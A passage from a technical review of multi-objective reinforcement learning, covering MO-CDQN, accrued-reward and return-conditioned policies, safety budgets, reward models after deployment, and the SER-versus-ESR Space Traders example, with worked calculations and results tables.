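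*Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) applies the same kind of critic to infrastructure maintenance. It combines the critic with a policy network from earlier work on maintenance, and this network handles the very large number of action combinations. The utility is non-linear and known in advance, and the criterion is ESR.

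Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks (MO-CDQN) has no separate policy network. It learns a distribution of future returns for each action in each state and chooses actions directly from these distributions. Each objective gets a row of evenly spaced values between a minimum and a maximum, and the combinations of these values form a grid. The network outputs a probability for every grid point and every action. To act, the algorithm follows four steps:

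1. It predicts the distribution of future returns for each action.
2. It adds the accrued reward to every grid point, which turns future returns into complete totals.
3. It applies the utility to each total and averages the results, weighted by their probabilities.
4. It picks an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher expected utility.

With discounting, the second step should also multiply the predicted future return by $\gamma^t$, because that return is discounted only to the current step, while the accrued reward is discounted to the start of the episode. The published formula omits this factor, so it is exact only when $\gamma = 1$.

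The algorithm learns from stored transitions. For each one, it takes the predicted distribution for the best next action, shrinks it by the discount factor and shifts it by the reward received. The shifted points no longer match the grid, so the algorithm divides each point's probability among the nearest grid points. It then adjusts the network to move its prediction towards the result.

On the toy task, the agent learned a probability of 1.00 for (3, 3) under one action, and 0.52 and 0.48 for the two outcomes of the other. A Q-learning variant for the same kind of utility failed the task, and Chouaki and colleagues conclude that a value-based method for ESR must represent the whole distribution. That is too strong, because the recursion in the previous section needs only one number for each augmented state, the expected utility. Learning a distribution is one way for the agent to reuse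 what it has learned across different accrued rewards.

### A gap in the convergence proof

Chouaki and colleagues give a proof that MO-CDQN converges to the best achievable expected utility. The proof requires that the utility never change by more than $K$ times the sum of the absolute changes in the objectives' totals, and that $\gamma K$ be below 1. Few of their own tasks meet this condition. Two of the six have utilities that jump, so no $K$ exists for them. In a third, the utility is the product of two totals that can each reach 1.5, so $K$ is 1.5 and the discount factor would have to be below two-thirds.

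The main theorem also fails as stated. According to the theorem, if two predictions of future returns differ in expected utility by some amount, then after one update they differ by at most $\gamma K$ times that amount. Let the utility be the smaller of the two totals, for which $K = 1$, and suppose one prediction is always (4, 0) and the other is always (0, 4). Both have a utility of 0. If the agent first receives a reward of (4, 0), the updated predictions are $(4 + 4\gamma,\, 0)$, with a utility of 0, and $(4,\, 4\gamma)$, with a utility of $4\gamma$. They now differ by $4\gamma$, but the theorem's bound is 0.

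As the paper describes it, the network takes only the state as input. The algorithm uses the accrued reward to evaluate the predicted returns, but the predictions can't depend on it. This is a problem because the agent's later choices do depend on the accrued reward. For example, two futures can seem equally poor to an agent that has accrued nothing but be very different for one that has already accrued (4, 0).

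A network that predicts future returns without the accrued reward as an input can lead the agent to a wrong choice. Suppose utility is the smaller of the two reward totals, and the agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random. It can then stop with an extra (3, 3) or continue to a state where it picks (4, 0) or (0, 4). It should continue and pick the reward it lacks, for a utility of 4. But the network was trained on agents that continued with either accrued reward, so it predicts (4, 0) and (0, 4) with equal probability. An agent with (4, 0) then estimates that continuing is worth 2 and stopping is worth 3, so it stops. Giving the network the accrued reward as an input would remove the error, but the network would have more to learn.

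### How the three methods compare

Chouaki and colleagues compared MO-CDQN with MOCAC and Expected Utility Policy Gradient on six benchmark tasks, and gave the two older methods twice as many training steps. They report the median over 11 runs on the two shorter tasks and over five on the others.

MO-CDQN learned faster than the other two on every task. On the fishing task, it reached a good policy in under 100,000 training steps, while MOCAC needed more than 200,000 for similar scores. In Four-Room, it had a satisfactory policy after 150,000 steps, and the other two failed to solve the task in a million. In Minecart, where the agent collects two kinds of ore, only MO-CDQN reached the best policy, although the others trained for five million steps. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, MO-CDQN's policies reached the top in fewer than 110 steps, and the others needed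 more than 160.

The Deep Sea Treasure experiment reused a scenario from the 2023 actor-critic paper. The submarine's crew must repay a debt by a deadline. If the treasure covers the debt in time, the crew keeps the rest. If they are late, they pay a fee and a penalty that grows with the square of the delay. If the treasure is too small, they go to prison, which has the lowest utility. MO-CDQN found a better policy than the other two methods in half the training steps.

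These tasks give little evidence about the effect of using accrued reward. In Fruit Tree, a benchmark where the agent walks down a binary tree and collects its reward at the end, the accrued reward is zero at every decision. In Deep Sea Treasure, the accrued treasure is zero at every decision and the accrued time penalty is minus one per move, so the accrued reward only gives the number of moves made. All three methods used the accrued reward to choose actions, and the main paper reports no run of MO-CDQN without it. The best direct evidence is still the 2018 comparison, where the benefit was large on one task and small on the other.

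### Sharing experience between several utilities

Policy gradient needs fresh episodes from the current policy, while MO-CDQN can learn from any stored experience, including another agent's. Chouaki and colleagues use this to train several agents at once, each with its own utility. At each step, every agent proposes an action and the algorithm carries out one at random. In a variant, the algorithm picks one agent at the start of each episode and takes only that agent's actions until the episode ends. Every agent then learns from all the experience. Actions that an agent would not have chosen serve as exploration for that agent.

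Five agents trained together for 500,000 steps, and each competing method trained for 100,000 steps per utility, so total experience was the same. One competitor, DPMORL, converts the task into an ordinary single-reward problem for each utility and applies a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The table gives median scores over five runs. The shared version is the one that picks an action at every step.

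| Task and utility | MO-CDQN alone | MO-CDQN, shared | MOCAC | Expected Utility Policy Gradient | DPMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit Tree, larger total | 8.55 | 8.52 | 8.05 | 8.06 | 8.94 |
| Fruit Tree, smaller total | 4.11 | 4.81 | 2.04 | 3.07 | 2.99 |
| Fruit Tree, product | 24.78 | 36.04 | 10.64 | 23.98 | 24.80 |
| Four-Room, product | 10.12 | 24.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.85 |

The shared version beat every older method on nine of the ten utilities tested. Each shared agent learned from five times as much experience as an agent trained alone, which probably explains much of the gain. The results also varied a lot between runs. For example, the Four-Room score of 24.64 has a standard deviation of 8.46.

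Much of the gap to the older methods comes from the short training runs. In the 2025 workshop version, Chouaki and colleagues gave Expected Utility Policy Gradient a million steps per utility. It then reached 98 percent of the shared version's score on the smaller total in Fruit Tree and 82 percent on the product, compared with 64 and 67 percent in the table. On the larger total, it scored slightly higher than the shared version. MOCAC got the same million steps but stayed well behind on the smaller total and the product. So the evidence that MO-CDQN needs less experience is stronger than the evidence that it ends with better policies.

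MO-CDQN's output grows quickly with the number of objectives because the network must output a probability for each action at each point on a grid. With 21 values per objective, the grid has 441 points for two objectives, 9,261 for three and about four million for five. The method also requires a finite set of actions, so a robot arm's continuous movements would have to be divided into discrete steps. The two policy-based methods handle continuous actions directly.

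In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) use a single network to learn a set of policies that treat the objectives fairly. One of their three methods adds accrued rewards to the state so that the agent can adjust its behaviour during the episode to make the outcome fairer.

### A safety budget in the state

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use a closely related idea to train agents that collect as much reward as possible while keeping some harm, such as collisions or wear, under a limit. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé list Geibel's work on such limits among the closest predecessors of their own method. Sauté RL, a 2022 method, adds the unused part of the safety budget to the state.

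Suppose the limit on the total cost is $d$. The agent starts with a budget $z_0 = d$ and subtracts each cost as it occurs:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \text{cost}_t$$

The remaining budget is $d$ minus the accrued cost, so the two contain the same information. The corresponding utility is the total reward, minus a large penalty if the budget ends below zero. As with a weighted sum, the agent does not need to track the reward collected so far. It needs only one extra number for each limit, so the augmented state is much smaller than with a general utility.

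For example, a delivery robot makes two trips per shift and may have at most one collision. The fast route gives a reward of 5 and leads to a collision with probability 0.1. The slow route gives a reward of 3 and is always safe. A robot that tracks its remaining collision budget takes the fast route first, because one collision is allowed. It then takes the fast route again if it has not had a collision, and the slow one otherwise. Its expected reward is $5 + 0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 9.8$, and it never breaks the limit.

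A robot that doesn't track its budget must choose both routes in advance. Two fast trips earn 10 but break the limit in one shift out of a hundred, while one fast and one slow trip earn 8 and never break it. A robot that tracks its budget gets almost all the reward of two fast trips without ever breaking the limit, provided it detects every collision.

### Why the agent needs rewards after training

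An ordinary agent uses rewards only to learn, so its designers can switch off the reward signal once its policy is fixed, if the environment stays the same. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state needs rewards for as long as it is in use, even if it never learns again, because the accrued reward is an input to its policy. They found no earlier paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning that reported this.

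In some applications, supplying rewards to a deployed agent takes no extra work. An agent that plays a video game or works in a simulator still has the reward mechanism it was trained with. Vamplew and Foale say the same of other mainly digital applications, such as online financial trading.

Accrued reward is harder to track on physical robots. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids using only camera images as the state, but they measured the reward with added thermal cameras, motion-capture systems and accelerometers. If the robot has one objective, they can remove this equipment after training. A robot with an augmented state needs it in every home or factory where it works, which may cost too much to be practical. If the equipment fails, the robot loses track of its accrued reward even though it can still see its surroundings.

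Agents that learn in simulation have a similar problem. A simulator can compute rewards from internal variables, such as the exact force on an object, that can't be measured on the real machine, so the reward signal is unavailable once the policy is transferred.

### Replacing the rewards with a learned model

Vamplew and Foale propose training a model to predict the reward vector from the state, the action and the next state, then using its predictions in place of the true rewards once the agent is deployed. Reward models are already common in other areas, including the training of chatbots from human feedback, but those models have to infer a reward that nobody has measured. The task here is much easier because the true rewards are available during training, so the model can learn from recorded examples.

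A model can still mislead an agent, as an extended version of their first example shows. The agent now starts with a choice between two actions. One leads to the earlier gamble, which gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and then a choice between the same two rewards. The other always gives a total of (3, 3). The utility is again the smaller of the two totals.

With true rewards, the agent should take the gamble and pick the reward it lacks, which earns 4 every time.

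If the same policy gets its rewards from the model, the outcome changes. The model was trained on (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) half the time for the same transition, so it predicts the average, (2, 2). The agent still takes the gamble, but its accrued reward is then one that did not occur in training, so its behaviour may be unpredictable. Whatever it does, it can't tell which reward it lacks, so it earns 2 on average, like an agent that sees only the current state.

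An agent that trained on the model's predictions chooses differently. It expects the gamble to give a total of (6, 2) or (2, 6), each with a utility of 2, so it takes the certain (3, 3) instead.

| Rewards used in training | Rewards available in use | Choice at the first step | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Gamble | 4 |
| True | Model's predictions | Gamble | 2 |
| Model's predictions | Model's predictions | Certain (3, 3) | 3 |

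Vamplew and Foale conclude that if rewards will be missing after deployment, designers should train the agent on the reward model from the start. The agent in the last row earns no more than one that ignores its accrued reward, which would also choose the certain (3, 3). In this example, the reward model prevents a bad decision but cannot recover the benefit of knowing the true total.

The loss arises because the reward varies even when the state, the action and the next state are the same. If these three always determine the reward, an accurate model reproduces the true total and the agent loses nothing. Designers can check their training data for this variation before they choose a model.

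Training on predicted rewards can also go wrong if the agent's utility is computed from the predictions. In a variant of the example, the gamble gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) and the episode then ends, while the safe action gives (1, 1). The model predicts (2, 2) for the gamble, with a utility of 2, so the agent gambles. But the gamble always leaves one objective at zero, so the agent's utility is 0, when the safe action would have given it 1.

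One possible way around this, based on the loss in Expected Utility Policy Gradient, is to give the policy the predicted total as its input but compute the utility in the loss from the true rewards, which are still available during training. The agent would then learn that the gamble is worth 0 in the changed example and 2 in the original one, and choose the safe action in both. Vamplew and Foale similarly compare the problem to learning with privileged information, where an algorithm has access during training to facts that the agent will not have later. They suggest adapting methods from that field but have not tested any.

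### When the reward signal is wrong

Vamplew and Foale discuss rewards that are missing or replaced by predictions, but their argument also has an implication for rewards that are wrong. If a fault or an attacker corrupts the reward signal after training, an ordinary agent's behavior doesn't change, because its policy doesn't use rewards. An agent with an augmented state uses the corrupted total as an input to its policy, so it may act differently at the next step.

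In the example with the certain (3, 3), suppose the sensor mixes up the two objectives with probability $q$. An agent that relies on the sensor picks the wrong reward in those episodes and gets zero utility, so its average utility is $4(1-q)$. If $q$ is above one quarter, taking the certain (3, 3) gives higher average utility. A policy trained with a reliable sensor will keep gambling because it cannot detect that the readings have become worse.

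Errors in the accrued reward also last longer than errors in the rest of the state. If a camera image gives the wrong position, the next image can correct it. The accrued reward is a running sum, so one misread reward stays in the total until the episode ends, and a small constant bias in the reward readings adds to the error at every step.

Someone who can write to the reward signal can therefore steer the agent without changing its network. If an agent is at the river with no fish and five steps left, a false report of two fish sends it into the woods, where it gathers wood it can't use. The safety budget is vulnerable in the same way. If the delivery robot's collision sensor fails silently, the robot acts as if its budget were intact, takes the fast route twice and breaks the limit in one shift out of a hundred. Its designers should protect and monitor the reward signal as carefully as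 any other sensor input that controls the robot.

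## Why is the reward so far not enough when the average outcome counts?

Under scalarised expected returns (SER), an agent that knows its accrued reward exactly can still lack the information it needs to choose well. Whether an action is good depends partly on what the same policy earns in episodes that went differently, and the accrued reward covers only the current episode.

Take the task from Vamplew and Foale in which the first reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the agent then chooses between the same two rewards, and the utility is the smaller total. Under ESR, the agent needs its accrued reward to score 4. To score the same task under SER, suppose the agent chooses (4, 0) with probability $p$ if its first reward was (4, 0), and with probability $q$ if its first reward was (0, 4). Its mean return is

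$$\left(2 + 2(p+q),\; 6 - 2(p+q)\right)$$

The smaller of these two numbers is highest when $p + q = 1$, where the mean is (4, 4) and the SER is 4. An agent that ignores its accrued reward and tosses a coin has $p = q = 1/2$, so it scores 4, although half its episodes end at (8, 0) or (0, 8). An agent that always takes more of the reward it already has ($p = 1$, $q = 0$) also scores 4, although none of its episodes are balanced.

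The best action after a first reward of (4, 0) depends on what the policy does after (0, 4). If the policy takes (4, 0) after (0, 4), it should take (0, 4) after (4, 0). If it takes (0, 4) after (0, 4), it should take (4, 0) after (4, 0). This is also why the backward recursion for ESR doesn't work for SER, since it starts from the utility of each episode's final total and SER assigns utility only to the average over episodes.

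### Accumulating expected rewards

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argued in 2022 that if chance affects the rewards but not the sequence of states, an agent learning for SER should add up the expected reward from each step instead of the reward it actually received.

Good and bad luck with rewards cancels out in the average over many episodes. An agent that reacts to its luck corrects an imbalance that other episodes would have cancelled, and it may give up reward to do so. For example, suppose the first reward is again (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, but the agent then chooses between (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). The utility is still the smaller of the two totals.

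| Running total | Choice after (4, 0) | Choice after (0, 4) | Mean return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rewards | (0, 5), ending at (4, 5) | (5, 0), ending at (5, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Expected rewards, always (2, 2) | (3, 3), ending at (7, 3) | (3, 3), ending at (3, 7) | (5, 5) | 5 | 3 |

An agent that tracks its actual rewards balances the objectives in every episode, which is right under ESR. Under SER, only the average over episodes counts, so the agent gives up reward to achieve a balance that the average would have had anyway.

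Using expected totals also has a drawback. In the original task the expected total is always (2, 2), and either second reward then leads to a utility of 2. A deterministic agent with this running total therefore gets a utility of 2, while choosing between the two rewards by coin toss gives 4. The mean return depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, so reacting to lucky rewards can never beat a suitable random choice under SER. But an agent that uses expected totals and must be deterministic can neither react to lucky rewards nor choose at random.

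In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues build the idea into Q-learning. After each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It uses the reward it received to update its estimate of the average immediate reward for that state and action.
2. It adds the estimate to the running total.
3. It joins the running total to the next state.
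4. It adds the running total to the estimated future return of each available action, and ranks the actions by the sums.

The agent still learns its estimates of future return from the actual rewards. Vamplew and Foale point out that this algorithm already has to learn a model of the average rewards, and that the model can keep supplying the running total after deployment. An SER agent of this kind therefore doesn't need a reward signal after training, unlike an ESR agent, which has to respond to the rewards it happens to receive.

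### Space Traders

Expected totals are not enough when the next state is also random. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley showed this in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* with a task called Space Traders. A trader takes a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg the trader can fly direct and risk meeting pirates, take a longer route that is always safe, or teleport, which takes no time but fails most often. A failure on either leg ends the episode.

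| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1 | 12 | – | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Objective one gives a reward of 1 when the trader gets back to A and 0 otherwise, so its average is the success rate. Objective two is the negative of the time taken. The user wants the shortest average time that still keeps the success rate at 0.88 or higher. SER is the natural criterion because a success rate is measured over many trips, and a single trip can only succeed or fail.

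With three routes on each leg, there are nine deterministic policies. Each name gives the outward route, then the return route, so DI means flying direct to B and taking the indirect route home. Each cell shows the success rate and average time.

| Outward route | Indirect return | Direct return | Teleport return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | II: 1, 22 | ID: 0.9, 19.9 | IT: 0.85, 12 |
| Direct | DI: 0.9, 14.5 | DD: 0.81, 12.61 | DT: 0.765, 5.5 |
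| Teleport | TI: 0.85, 8.5 | TD: 0.765, 6.715 | TT: 0.7225, 0 |

The outward leg of DI takes 5.5 on average, and nine in ten trips continue home, which takes another 10, so the average total is 14.5. Only II, ID and DI have a success rate of at least 0.88, and DI is the fastest of them.

A Q-learning agent with an accrued reward does not find DI. When it reaches B, its accrued reward on objective one is 0 whichever route it took, because the only reward for success comes at the end. It therefore chooses a return route without regard to how it reached B. Teleporting succeeds with probability 0.85, which is below the threshold. The direct and indirect routes both meet the threshold, and the direct one is faster, so the agent always flies direct from B.

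At A, the agent then has only ID, DD and TD to choose from, and only ID has a high enough success rate. It therefore chooses ID, even though DI has the same success rate and takes 5.4 units less time, so DI Pareto-dominates ID.

The mistake is to judge the return leg as if every trip reached B. If the trader flies direct from A, one trip in ten fails before reaching B. To reach 0.88 overall, the trips that arrive must get home with probability at least $0.88/0.9 \approx 0.978$, and only the indirect route is that safe. If the trader takes the indirect route out, every trip arrives and a success rate of 0.88 on the return leg is enough. The trader would choose correctly at B if it were given the figure that matches its outbound route, and some methods do pass a promised average on to each successor state.

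Remembering more about the current trip would not be enough, because the failures happened on other trips. The best policy, DI, needs no memory, since it always takes the same route from the same planet. The accrued time would tell the agent which route it had taken to B, but the rule for comparing actions doesn't use that information to check the success rate.

With ESR as the criterion, the agent would be consistent but would solve a different problem. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley note that an ESR agent would try to meet the success threshold in every episode. Only policy II can do that, and it takes 22 units of time on average, compared with 14.5 for DI.

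### A choice that depends on another branch

Planning researchers knew of this difficulty before it came up in reinforcement learning. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley reproduce a 2007 example by Bryce and others in which the first action has a cost of 1 and leads to one of two branches.

| Branch | Probability | Plan | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | Careful | 50 | 1 |
| One | 0.2 | Cheap | 10 | 0.5 |
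| Two | 0.8 | Careful | 30 | 0.75 |
| Two | 0.8 | Cheap | 0 | 0 |

The user wants an average success rate of at least 0.6 at the lowest average cost. The best choice is the cheap plan on branch one and the careful plan on branch two, which gives an average success rate of 0.7 and an average cost of 27. An agent that applies the threshold to each branch separately rejects the cheap plan on branch one, because its success rate there is only 0.5, and ends up with an average cost of 35.

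The accrued cost is 1 on both branches, so it doesn't help the agent choose. A fixed rule for branch one doesn't help either, because the right action there depends on the chance of success on branch two. If the careful plan on branch two succeeded with probability 0.55 instead of 0.75, the cheap plan on branch one would bring the overall success rate to only 0.54, and the agent would have to use the careful plan on branch one as well.

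### What a random mixture can do

If the user accepts randomness, DI is no longer the best policy. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider a mixture policy that follows TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35:

$$0.65 \times (0.85, -8.5) + 0.35 \times (1, -22) = (0.9025, -13.225)$$

The mixture succeeds slightly more often than DI and takes less time, so it dominates DI on average. Raising the probability of TI to 0.8 would lower the success rate to exactly 0.88 and the average time to 11.2. Both policies in the mixture take the indirect route home, so the trader needs to randomise only once, at A.

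The drawback is that the trips differ a lot. About two-thirds start with a teleport that fails 15 percent of the time, and the others take 22 units with no risk. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley think many users would prefer the more consistent results of a deterministic policy, so finding DI is still a useful goal.

### Three attempts to find DI

Ding and colleagues tested whether changing the rewards or the algorithm would let Q-learning find the best deterministic policy. They ran each method 20 times, for 20,000 episodes a run, and counted the runs that ended with the SER-optimal policy. They kept the learning rate, which determines how far each new result moves an estimate, at 0.01 in one set of runs and lowered it steadily to zero in the other.

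Two variants of Space Traders test whether a method that works on the original also works elsewhere. One adds a state on the direct route from A, so that the agent learns of a failure one step later. The other swaps the travel times of the two legs, which makes ID the best policy.

| Method | Task | Successful runs of 20, constant rate | Successful runs of 20, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with expected totals | Original | 1 | 0 |
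| Redesigned rewards | Original | 10 | 20 |
| Redesigned rewards | Extra state | 0 | 0 |
| Global statistics | Original | 15 | 20 |
| Global statistics | Swapped times | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-policy options | Original | 14 | 20 |
| Whole-policy options | Swapped times | 13 | 19 |
| Whole-policy options | Extra state | 10 | 20 |

The unmodified algorithm behaved as the derivation predicts. With a falling learning rate, all 20 runs ended at ID. With a constant rate, 13 ended at ID, four at II, two at IT, which misses the required success rate, and one at DI, the only success. That success was due to noise, since no run reached DI when the falling learning rate removed the noise.

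The redesigned rewards include −1 on objective one for every failure, so the success threshold becomes $0.88 \times 1 + 0.12 \times (-1) = 0.76$. Flying direct from A now has an expected reward of −0.1 on objective one, so the agent arrives at B with a running total of −0.1. It calculates 0.9 for the indirect return and 0.7 for the direct one, and takes the indirect return because only that meets the threshold. If it reaches B by the indirect route, its total is 0 and the direct return is worth 0.8, so it can fly back direct.

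This works only because the running total averages over successful and failed trips. In the variant with the extra state, the penalty comes after the agent has left the path to B, so the total for trips that reach B is again 0, and all 20 runs with a falling rate end at ID. How the algorithm averages also matters. Vamplew and Foale describe a version of the running total that uses the expected reward for each combination of state, action and next state. In that version a successful flight to B would count as 0, so the redesigned rewards would not help even in the original task.

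**Global statistics.** An algorithm called MOSS estimates the average over all episodes, including those that never reach the current state. For each action $a$ in state $s$, it computes

$$\mathbf{U}(a) = p(s)\left(\mathbf{P}(s) + \mathbf{Q}(s, a)\right) + \left(1 - p(s)\right)\mathbf{E}_{\text{not } s}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of episodes that visit $s$, $\mathbf{P}(s)$ is the average accrued reward on arrival, $\mathbf{Q}(s, a)$ is the estimated future return, and $\mathbf{E}_{\text{not } s}$ is the average return of episodes that don't visit $s$. If the agent always flies direct from A, then at B the formula gives the indirect return a value of

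$$0.9 \times \left((0, -6) + (1, -10)\right) + 0.1 \times (0, -1) = (0.9, -14.5)$$

which is the true average of DI. The same calculation for the direct return gives a success rate of 0.81, so the agent rejects it.

The formula is correct if the statistics come from the policy that the agent is evaluating, but MOSS collects them from all its episodes, including those where it explores other routes. In the variant with swapped times, the agent should take the indirect route out and fly direct home, with a success rate of 0.9. However, if exploration makes more than about 2.2 percent of trips fail before B, $p(s) \times 0.9$ falls below 0.88 and MOSS rejects the direct return. With a falling learning rate, it chose DI in all 20 runs, although ID has the same success rate and is 3.2 units faster.

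This bias also favours the indirect return in the original task, where it happens to be the right choice, so the 20 successes in that task are weaker evidence for MOSS than they seem. Ding and colleagues also tried a version that gathered its statistics in a separate phase, using only the agent's current best policy, and it had the same problems.

In the last method, whole-policy options, the agent picks one of the nine policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, so it makes no decisions at B. It learns the average return of each policy. With a falling learning rate, it found the best policy in 59 of 60 runs across the three tasks.

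Its weakness is that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions in each state, two states give nine deterministic policies, ten give 59,049 and 20 give about 3.5 billion. Ding and colleagues speculate that an agent could choose again partway through an episode, but only in states where the next state is certain. This wouldn't help in Space Traders, where both decisions have uncertain results.

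### Why noisy estimates matter so much

The options method also shows how much harm noise does by itself. It never makes a local decision, so once every policy has had enough trials, only errors in the estimated averages can make it choose the wrong one. With a constant learning rate, it missed the best policy in 23 of 60 runs.

Each estimate is a running average that gives recent episodes the most weight. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a true success rate of 0.9, its standard deviation is roughly 0.02, which is also the distance between 0.9 and the threshold. DI will therefore often seem to miss the requirement even though it meets it. In one run, a few lucky successes in a row pushed the estimate for DD, whose true success rate is 0.81, above the threshold.

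With a single objective, a small error can only cause a small loss, because the agent confuses two actions only if their values are close. But with a threshold, overestimating the success rate of TI by 0.03 is enough to make the agent accept a policy that doesn't meet the user's requirement. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise in a small table of values, but Ding and colleagues expect noise to be a bigger problem for neural networks, which add approximation errors.

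The problem may have gone unreported for so long partly because of the benchmarks researchers used. The first widely adopted set had three fully deterministic tasks and one with a single random event. A newer collection, MO-Gymnasium, has more randomness, but often only in the starting state.

### Remembering the whole trajectory

Vincent published K-learning in 2024. As Ding and colleagues describe it, the algorithm adds a new set of estimates, called K-values, and makes both these and its Q-values depend on the agent's entire trajectory, not just the reward so far. On most runs it learns the SER-optimal policy for Space Traders and similar tasks.

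Keeping the full history takes more memory. If the algorithm stores its values in a table, the table grows exponentially with the number of states. In Space Traders only three histories lead to B, but if each step offered three actions, each with two possible results, there would be about 60 million histories after ten steps. Under ESR, planning methods such as RAVI save memory by keeping only a running total and a step count. K-learning gives up this saving to find the best policy under SER.

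Policy-gradient methods are another way to avoid this problem, because they adjust all of the policy's choices together according to its results and don't have to settle the return leg separately. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley were concerned that most of these methods produce stochastic policies. Ding and colleagues cite newer work by Röpke and others, in which the policies learned by policy-gradient algorithms for non-linear utilities usually became deterministic during training.

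### One task judged over a day, a month and many months

Mertens and colleagues used a policy-gradient method for the SER agent in their experiment with toxic work. They point out that exposure can do harm over several timescales at once, through a high dose in one day, a high total over a month, and a high average over many months. Each timescale needs its own criterion.

Each day, three workers share out three tasks. A worker's dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus some random noise. The toxicities are 70, 25 and 10, and the skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, so the most toxic task gives the most skilled worker 17.5 units a day and the least skilled worker 56. The monthly utility adds up one term per worker:

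$$u(\mathbf{G}) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.02(G_i + 400)}}$$

Here $G_i$ is the negative of worker $i$'s total dose. Each term is close to 1 for a low dose, 0.5 at 400 units and close to 0 for a high dose. The ESR and SER agents use this monthly utility. A third agent applies a similar function, with a limit of 25 units, to each day's doses and adds up the results.

The ESR agent rotated the workers evenly, and the SER agent spared the two more skilled ones. The even rotation sometimes took workers over the daily limit. The agent with the daily utility rarely moved workers off the tasks that matched their skills. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all within the limit, but that worker gets 525 units a month.

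Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the utilities for the three timescales together and searched for a good policy with an evolutionary algorithm. The policy it found gave the most toxic task to the least skilled worker even more often than the SER agent did. They conclude that the company in the example needs more staff or better protection. An employer who looked only at daily or monthly doses might miss this.

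But not all the differences between these rotas come from the criteria. Without the noise, three simple rotas get the following scores under the monthly utility.

| Rota | Monthly doses | Utility, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker on the task that matches their skill | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 |
| Rotation with everyone at 400 | 400, 400, 400 | 1.50 |
| Least skilled worker always on the most toxic task | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 |

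The noise in a month's total is small enough that ESR and SER rank these rotas in the same order. The ESR agent's balanced rotation was therefore not the best rota under its own criterion, and the difference between the two agents probably comes from their learning algorithms. The combined search has a similar problem. Without noise, the product of the three utilities is about 11 for the rota that matches tasks to skills and about 8 for the one that always gives the least skilled worker the most toxic task.

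The contrast between daily and monthly scoring is more reliable. The best rota for the daily utility matches tasks to skills, and it leaves one worker 125 units over the monthly threshold.

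## How is one network trained to reach any return vector asked of it?

A return-conditioned policy counts down where an augmented state counts up. At the start of an episode the user sets a target return vector $\mathbf{g}_0$, and after each step the agent subtracts the reward it has just received. What is left is the remaining target:

$$\mathbf{g}_t = \mathbf{g}_0 - \mathbf{c}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_t$ is the accrued reward. For a fixed target, the accrued reward and the remaining target can each be computed from the other, so a policy has the same information with either one as input. A return-conditioned agent therefore also needs its reward signal for as long as it is in use. The safety budget from the earlier section is computed in the same way as the remaining target, with a limit on harm as the target.

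A return-conditioned agent needs only the total return the user wants, and the user can name a different one for each episode without retraining. An agent with an augmented state instead learns from a utility function that ranks totals.

In the two-step task, a gives (10, 0), b gives (0, 1), c gives (1, 0) and d gives (0, 10). An agent that follows its target correctly behaves as follows.

| Target | Step one | Remaining target | Step two | Total |
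|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 0) | a | (1, 0) | c | (11, 0) |
| (10, 10) | a | (0, 10) | d | (10, 10) |
| (0, 11) | b | (0, 10) | d | (0, 11) |

An agent that has taken b while aiming for (0, 11) still has (0, 10) to collect. It does not switch plans halfway, because option c gives (1, 0), which doesn't match the remaining target. The targets (10, 10) and (0, 11) lead to the same remaining target at step two, although the accrued rewards differ. The policy cannot distinguish the two plans at that point and doesn't need to, because d completes both.

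The subtraction does not prevent a bad total. If the user sets the target (1, 1), the agent takes b and then c and receives exactly that return. To get a good total, the user has to pick a target from the Pareto front, and the policy has to have learned which actions lead there.

### Learning from episodes that went badly

Two groups published the training method in December 2019. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) notes that standard reinforcement learning predicts rewards from actions. His method instead takes a desired reward and a time limit as inputs and outputs an action. He already allowed the reward to be a vector, with entries for things like pain, energy and time. He developed the method for deterministic environments first.

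The method treats each past episode, in hindsight, as a correct example of how to get the return it produced, even if that return was poor. The agent can therefore learn from every episode by supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy that results from a set of past episodes as a ratio of counts:

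$$B(a \mid s, \mathbf{g}, h) = \frac{N(s, \mathbf{g}, h, a)}{N(s, \mathbf{g}, h)}$$

The denominator counts the stretches of experience that begin in state $s$, last $h$ steps and earn $\mathbf{g}$. The numerator counts those that also begin with action $a$. If the agent has tried each of the four plans in the two-step task once, the eight recorded steps give this table.

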